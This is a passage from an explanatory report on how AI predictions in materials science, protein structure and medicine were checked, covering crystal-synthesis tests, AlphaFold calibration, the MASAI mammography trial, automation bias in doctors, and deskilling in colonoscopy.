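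Eight of the 34 targets formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Three of the eight were already known. GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si were new compounds by the strict standard. Of the other two, one was the first structure reported for a composition known since 1974, and the other was a new composition in a familiar structure type. Ten targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and most of the rest split into several compounds.

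For three of the experiment's targets, the team could not tell from the measurements whether it had made the predicted structure or its disordered version. Two of these depended on the arrangement of iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost identically, so the peak that would reveal ordering is at most 0.04% as strong as the main one. Novelty was also hard to check. The team had used the databases' own labels to screen out known compounds, and found the papers describing the three old ones only in a later, more thorough search. The databases also conflicted on stability. Of 31 targets that appeared in more than one, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

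In 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a generative model that designs crystals with requested properties. Asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, it suggested TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A laboratory made the compound and measured 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the target. But the tantalum and chromium atoms shared sites in the crystal, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971. The experiment gave some support to MatterGen as a design tool, while a search of old papers showed that the material was not new.

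As of late 2026, critics and defenders now mostly agree on the facts of A-Lab, but nobody has tested a random sample of GNoME's predictions in a laboratory and published both the successes and the failures. The Florida result suggests that such a test would confirm some predictions but refute most. However, the 34 candidates in the Florida work were chosen for convenience as well as stability, so their success rate doesn't carry over directly to GNoME.

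### How biologists checked AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). Before that database existed, biologists had already learned how good the method was from a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

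CASP, a competition in predicting protein structures, has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequences and submit predictions by a deadline, so they cannot tune their systems to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. The main score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its measured position. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and scores above about 90 are roughly comparable with experiment.

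The contest measures average accuracy, but a biologist usually cares about one part of one protein. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match experiment. Suppose there are 20 such distances, and the prediction is within 0.5 ångströms of the experimental value for 12 of them, within 1 for 16, within 2 for 19 and within 4 for all 20. The true score is the average of 60, 80, 95 and 100%, or about 84. AlphaFold estimates this score without seeing the experimental structure.

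A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy that people later measure. In a 2021 Nature paper, John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaFold's score on about 10,800 protein chains whose structures appeared after its training data ended. On the line fitted to the results, an average predicted score of 90 corresponded to a measured score of about 89. Individual chains scattered around that line, with a correlation of 0.76, so the score is a good guide on average but less reliable for a single protein.

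In a 2023 Nature Methods paper, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested the confident predictions more strictly, comparing AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data from 102 crystals. They processed the data without using the structures other scientists had already fitted to them. Many predictions matched very closely. But errors in the most confident parts were about twice as large as those in experimental structures, and about 10% of those parts were too inaccurate for detailed work such as designing drugs. Some confident predictions had the right local shape but placed one section of the protein at the wrong angle to another. The researchers advised biologists to treat even a confident prediction as a hypothesis.

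### Why crystals were harder to check

Protein researchers had CASP, a shared test with hidden answers, but materials scientists had no equivalent. CASP exposes wrong predictions because somebody has measured the shape of every protein in it. The closest thing for crystals was the 736 GNoME predictions that matched crystals other scientists had made independently. That comparison could show only successes, because catalogues don't list crystals that nobody has managed to make.

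AlphaFold's users already knew that the protein existed and wanted its shape, so nobody had to decide whether it was new. The crystal predictions combined the claims that a compound could exist, that it had a particular structure and that it was new. The A-Lab dispute was partly about which of these claims had to be true for a result to count as a success.

GNoME's stability figure also did not work as a confidence score. It is a calculated energy difference, and Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between it and whether A-Lab made a target compound. In the Florida test, compounds further below the hull did form more often, but the databases' values for the same compound sometimes differed by about 0.1 eV per atom, more than most of the margins in question.

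Working out a protein's structure can take months or years, far longer than melting a few metals together. But biologists had already determined the structures used to train AlphaFold, and CASP tested predictions against structures that laboratories were already working out, so neither needed extra experiments. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, give scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis as the reasons why materials science needs a different approach from image and language generation.

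A failed synthesis is also hard to interpret, because the recipe may be at fault. Only 30% of A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target. After the robots failed to make two compounds, people made them by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable.

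Choosing which predictions to try would help more than building faster robots. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked back at their 34 targets and kept only those that a model rated unlikely to be disordered, that lay below the OQMD hull, and that would not distort spontaneously. Eleven passed, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. The team found these filters after seeing the results, so the figures probably overstate how well the filters work. A fair test would fix the filters and publish the predictions first, then report every attempt, including failures.

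## Doctors who diagnose with AI, and whether they catch its errors

When a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the screening programme calls the woman back, and a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. Women whose mammograms look clear don't get biopsies, so biopsies show how many of the programme's alarms were right but not how many cancers it missed. A Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, with about 106,000 women, checked for missed cancers by waiting to see who developed the disease.

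### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to this procedure or to reading with AI support. The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read, but switched on the system's marks around suspicious spots only at the end. They were told to call back any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

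Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the later outcomes in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

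| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only seven more false alarms, while the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse than the standard on this measure, and it met that aim. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026),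 which draws on The Lancet's announcement, presents the 12% reduction as a finding.

Counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355, although randomly assigned groups of this size should have had about the same number. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening anyway. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does more harm than good. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, because most of the extra ones were small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) notes in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

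Nobody can say why Transpara gave a particular mammogram a score of 10, and its maker does not share the code. The trial could still assess the system without explaining any individual score. Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading, so any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the reading procedure. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, provided a check on the radiologists' decisions to clear women. The trial's results support only the average performance of the procedure, as carried out by these radiologists with this software, and do not show that any one woman's mammogram was read correctly.

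The radiologists limited false alarms by calling back only 38.9% of the women whom the system had placed in the top 1% of risk, or about 255 of 655. Calling back all of them would have added several hundred false alarms.

Other programmes may not get the same result, because the trial used one country, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, and most of its radiologists were highly experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis published in September 2026, estimates that the accuracy of such systems in a new setting could fall between 0.73 and 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and recommends testing them locally. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, but the interval cancer results did not appear until January 2026, so a hospital that now buys a newer version of the software is relying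 on evidence about an older one.

Women could object to taking part, since the invitation mentioned the trial and anyone could opt out at the visit. Only 172 did.

### When the advice is wrong

The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, hoping that a low score would discourage false alarms and a high score would make them look harder. When radiologists are swayed by a wrong score, this is called automation bias.

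Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks that guides follow-up. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

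Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but included only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how dangerous a mammogram looked.

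These drops probably exaggerate the harm in an ordinary clinic. They compare radiologists' accuracy after right advice with their accuracy after wrong advice, so part of each drop may come from the right advice helping them. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in a system fit for use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists follow bad advice, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in real screening.

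AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. In a study published in July 2026, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers spent less time looking at the relevant areas. This matters for a design like MASAI's, where one radiologist reads most mammograms alone, knowing that the AI has scored them as low or intermediate risk.

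Such losses can coexist with a good trial result. Suppose an AI system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers become 32 percentage points worse at spotting those 10. They then miss about three more cancers per 100. If the system's prompts also make readers four points better at spotting the other 90, they find between three and four more of those, and the programme detects slightly more cancers overall. Experiments that plant errors measure the loss when the system is wrong, while a trial like MASAI measures the net effect.

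Experience helps doctors catch AI errors, although the evidence conflicts on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). These false findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group had about three readers, so one expert who was unusually unwilling to defer to the AI could account for much of the difference. Today's experts also learned to read scans without AI, and future experts may not.

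Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way, even those who have learned about the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

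The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on a reasoning score, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

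The trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it can't show that the course was useless. It also can't show that the problem is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

Warnings tied to the particular case may help doctors more than general training does. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

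Results from real clinics may be less worrying than these tests. The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from doctors who had received an AI system's assessment of a patient with notes from doctors who had not, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. If the doctors had been copying the system's assessments, their notes should have looked different. But the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

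### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of doctors working with a chatbot. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the whole answer, not just the final diagnosis.

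The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That 92% came from three attempts at the same six cases. The model's 16-point lead over physicians without GPT-4 has a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined the model's prompt, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have narrowed the gap, but they did not test this.

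Later trials give a more favourable picture of doctors with AI than that 2-point difference:

- *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gave 92 physicians five cases in which information arrived in stages and asked how they would manage the patient. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.
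- In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on language models completed a trial much like Goh's. Those with a model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%.
- *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose the same 40 cases before and after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for those with intermediate seniority and from 59% to 83% for senior physicians.
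- A trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, found no gain in accuracy on rheumatology cases, but physicians worked faster, as MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports.

So the lack of benefit in Goh's trial does not hold everywhere. The gain seems to depend on how well the doctors did on their own. The American physicians in Goh's trial scored 74% without the model, so they had less to gain than the Pakistani physicians, who scored 42.6%, or the orthopaedic physicians facing rare diseases. The orthopaedic study had no group that tried the cases twice without the model, so some of its gain may come from a second look. Training may also have contributed to the gain in Pakistan, but everyone in that trial had taken the course, so its effect can't be separated from the model's.

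Goh's second finding, that the model alone outperformed physicians, has held up better. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone beat physicians who were using it by 11.5 points. A study published in Science in April 2026 compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians on real emergency department cases. Early in each case, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, against 50% to 55% for physicians, according to R&D World. In Goh's trial, clinicians had summarised the cases in advance, which may have made them easier for the model. The Science study used unedited records, as co-senior author Adam Rodman explained in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). The researchers said the results do not mean AI is ready to practise on its own.

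If the model alone scores higher than the doctor with the model, the doctor must be rejecting or failing to use good advice more often than correcting bad advice. Yet in the trials with planted errors, doctors accepted bad advice too often. Both problems can come from difficulty telling good advice from bad. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, suggests that students could tell that AI had influenced them but not whether it had helped. AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26, and both groups rated its influence higher than did the students whose accuracy did not change.

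Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more reliably in mammography because it marks a spot on the image, and the radiologist can look there to check it. A proposed diagnosis comes as a fluent conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. No trial has tested this idea directly, but it fits two cases in cryptography, where a stolen key was easy to check and a claimed speed-up took two researchers nearly a month to verify.

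### Whether explanations help

A common remedy is to have the system explain its predictions, so that doctors can notice when its reasons are bad. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 clinicians, mostly hospital doctors, written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, treated being 80 or older as a sign of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

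Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model raised that by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, but this difference of about two points was not statistically significant. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians still did not discount the predictions. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased.

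Heat maps have done little better in other studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review published in May 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

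The best recent evidence that explanations help doctors comes from a study of text explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of how it reached its conclusion. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. The other two formats brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither statistically significant.

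Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give that claim little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. The rate was 63% to 80% for those who saw a ranked list of diagnoses, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks like careful work.

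Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to reason step by step. It was then right in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on its list. When the researchers kept only cases in which the three formats were all right or all wrong, step-by-step answers no longer had a significant advantage. But this restriction also removed the cases where the format mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured step-by-step answers. The experiment is a reason to prefer such answers, but not to expect doctors to catch errors by reading them.

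In a 2021 article in The Lancet Digital Health, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explanations of individual predictions a "false hope". A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction but not which features in those parts mattered, so a doctor who sees a patch of lung highlighted will tend to assume that the system relied on the same features a doctor would. Sánchez adds that these explanations are approximations made after the prediction, and that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see rigorous validation, including tests at hospitals that did not help build the system, much as doctors prescribe paracetamol because it has been validated, although nobody fully understands how it works.

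Defenders of explainable systems reply that validation can miss a model that is right for bad reasons. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Inspecting the model showed that one of its strong signals was a visit from a priest. That signal would hold up in a test on the hospital's records, because priests do visit the dying, but the model could make errors if visiting habits changed.

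Rich Caruana and colleagues described a more dangerous case in 2015. A pneumonia model had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Testing the model on more records from similar hospitals would have made the mistake look correct. The researchers caught it because they used a type of model whose rules people can read directly.

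This disagreement is partly about who reads the explanation. Developers and auditors have time to examine a whole model for rules that make no medical sense, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for this. A doctor with one patient and one heat map has much less information. The only direct test for the asthma problem is a trial in which doctors act on a model's advice and researchers follow the patients. MASAI was such a trial, but few systems have been tested this way.

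### The sepsis alarm

Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before any independent evaluation of it appeared. The model, made by Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, monitors patients' records and warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first large independent evaluation in JAMA Internal Medicine, covering 38,455 hospital stays.

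Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that it would score a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alarm level the researchers tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other stays. In every 1,000 stays, it caught 22 of about 66 sepsis cases and set off about 159 false alarms. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on.

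The staff who saw the alarms every day were badly placed to notice this failure. When a nurse answers a false alarm, the patient turns out to be fine, which can happen with a good alarm too. A missed case produces no alarm, and a doctor who spots the sepsis unaided has no reason to check the model's score. To find the failure, someone had to collect thousands of records, decide by a fixed rule which patients had developed sepsis, and compare the results with the model's scores. Michigan had researchers who could do that, but many hospitals do not. Patients could not have objected either, since few would have known that the model existed.

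Even a test like Michigan's can miss some failures. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial program that chose patients for extra care, using the records of 49,618 people. The program accurately predicted each patient's future cost, which served as a stand-in for illness. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed this error, much as a Lean checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. In a simulation that ranked patients by illness instead, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

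## Endoscopists after the AI is switched off, and how expertise is kept

Doctors who use AI every day sometimes have to work without it, because the system fails or they move to a hospital that doesn't have it. They also need their own skill while using the AI, to notice when it misses something. Most of the evidence on whether they keep that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel.

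The endoscopist pushes the camera to the far end of the bowel and withdraws it slowly, looking for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the doctor usually removes these on the spot. Computer-aided detection runs a neural network on the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor then decides whether it is one.

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each extra percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of a later cancer. Across 44 randomised trials, AI raised the average rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Much of the gain came from very small adenomas,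 which seldom become cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents bowel cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026).

### The Polish study

In late 2021 four Polish endoscopy centres installed an AI detection system for a trial. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies unaided. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on a machine. They compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the installation with those from the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

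The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, so they may have missed adenomas in about 39 people. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it appeared at all four centres.

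Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability, and it fits the timing better, because someone with 27 years of experience who still does half the work without AI is unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were somewhat younger, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. The statistical adjustment for age used only two groups, over 60 and under 60.

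Another reason for doubt is that on days with AI the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before the AI arrived. A randomised trial of the same product had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which should have raised 28.4% to about 34%. Either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the study doesn't show which.

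Detection rates also fell unevenly. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. By my calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. Sánchez calls the result a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish one.

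In the later Polish period, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the doctors' starting rate. If the fall is real, a trial that compares AI days with non-AI days among doctors already used to AI could make the AI look better than it is.

### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were relative beginners who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six were more experienced.

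The beginners found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that AI had helped beginners while it was on but had no lasting effect, good or bad.

The beginners' 36.3% detection rate in the last phase mostly reflects who did the colonoscopies, rather than beginners keeping part of their gain. The three with the lowest starting rates did 299 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 in the last. The other four barely changed, going from 37.5% to 38.8%. By then they had more than a year of extra practice, which might have improved their detection anyway, so the flat result could hide a small loss.

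| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 beginners |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| AI use during the later measurement | On other days | None |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma, usually confirmed in a laboratory | A polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; beginners: 31.9% and 36.3% |
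| Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); beginners: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found something less often afterwards. The two studies' intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so their results may be compatible even though they seem to disagree. An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial found no evidence of deskilling, but it was too small to rule out a loss of that size.

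The measures could also explain part of the difference. The extra adenomas found with AI are mostly small, and a doctor who has come to rely on it might start to miss those first. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so the Polish doctors may also have been missing mainly smaller ones.

The doctors' exposure to AI also differed. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI knowing that it might be back the next day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI held steady during the period when AI was in use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, but the doctors' skill could have improved for other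 reasons over three years.

A decisive study would randomly assign endoscopists, not only patients, with half starting to use AI at once and the other half six months later. A change like the Polish screening suspension would then affect both groups alike. Each group would do some colonoscopies without AI throughout the study, on randomly chosen days, and pathologists would confirm the adenomas. The study should also follow the doctors after AI is taken away, to see whether any loss of skill lasts. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI.

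Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, it would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and probably more, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

### Trainees who learn with AI

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. A trainee has no earlier performance to measure a decline against, so researchers have to compare people who learned with the machine and people who learned without it.

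*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists in Poland. Three had trained with AI and three without, each over at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then did unaided, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer withdrawing the camera, and the researchers think that the frequent alerts had taught them to look more carefully.

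This is the opposite of never-skilling, but six doctors are too few to establish it. The published confidence interval (2.9 to 7.6 points) accounts for variation among the 6,000 patients but not among the six doctors. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual doctors typically differ by five points, two random groups of three will often differ by four or more. The study also did not assign trainees to AI at random.

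### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who run automated factories and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, whose main job is then to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The process behaves strangely during a fault, so the person taking over may need more skill than someone who runs it by hand every day.

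Automation also takes away practice. Bainbridge (1983) gives the example of changing a process from one level to another. An experienced operator makes a few moves and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target in both directions. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when taking over. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) also describes people who monitor a process but had no hands-on experience before it was automated, the control-room equivalent of never-skilling.

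Spadaccini and colleagues report that the polyps AI misses during colonoscopy probably include many flat ones and others that look much like the normal bowel wall, because the systems saw few of them in training. People also find these polyps hard to see. A doctor who lets the AI find the easy polyps therefore has to find the difficult ones with less practice.

Studies of pilots suggest that Bainbridge was partly right. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots' skill at flying by hand, particularly at controlling their speed, was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks,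 such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

That last result matters for the Polish study. If skill depends on staying mentally engaged while the AI works, a doctor can do hundreds of colonoscopies with it and get little practice.

### Programmers and school pupils

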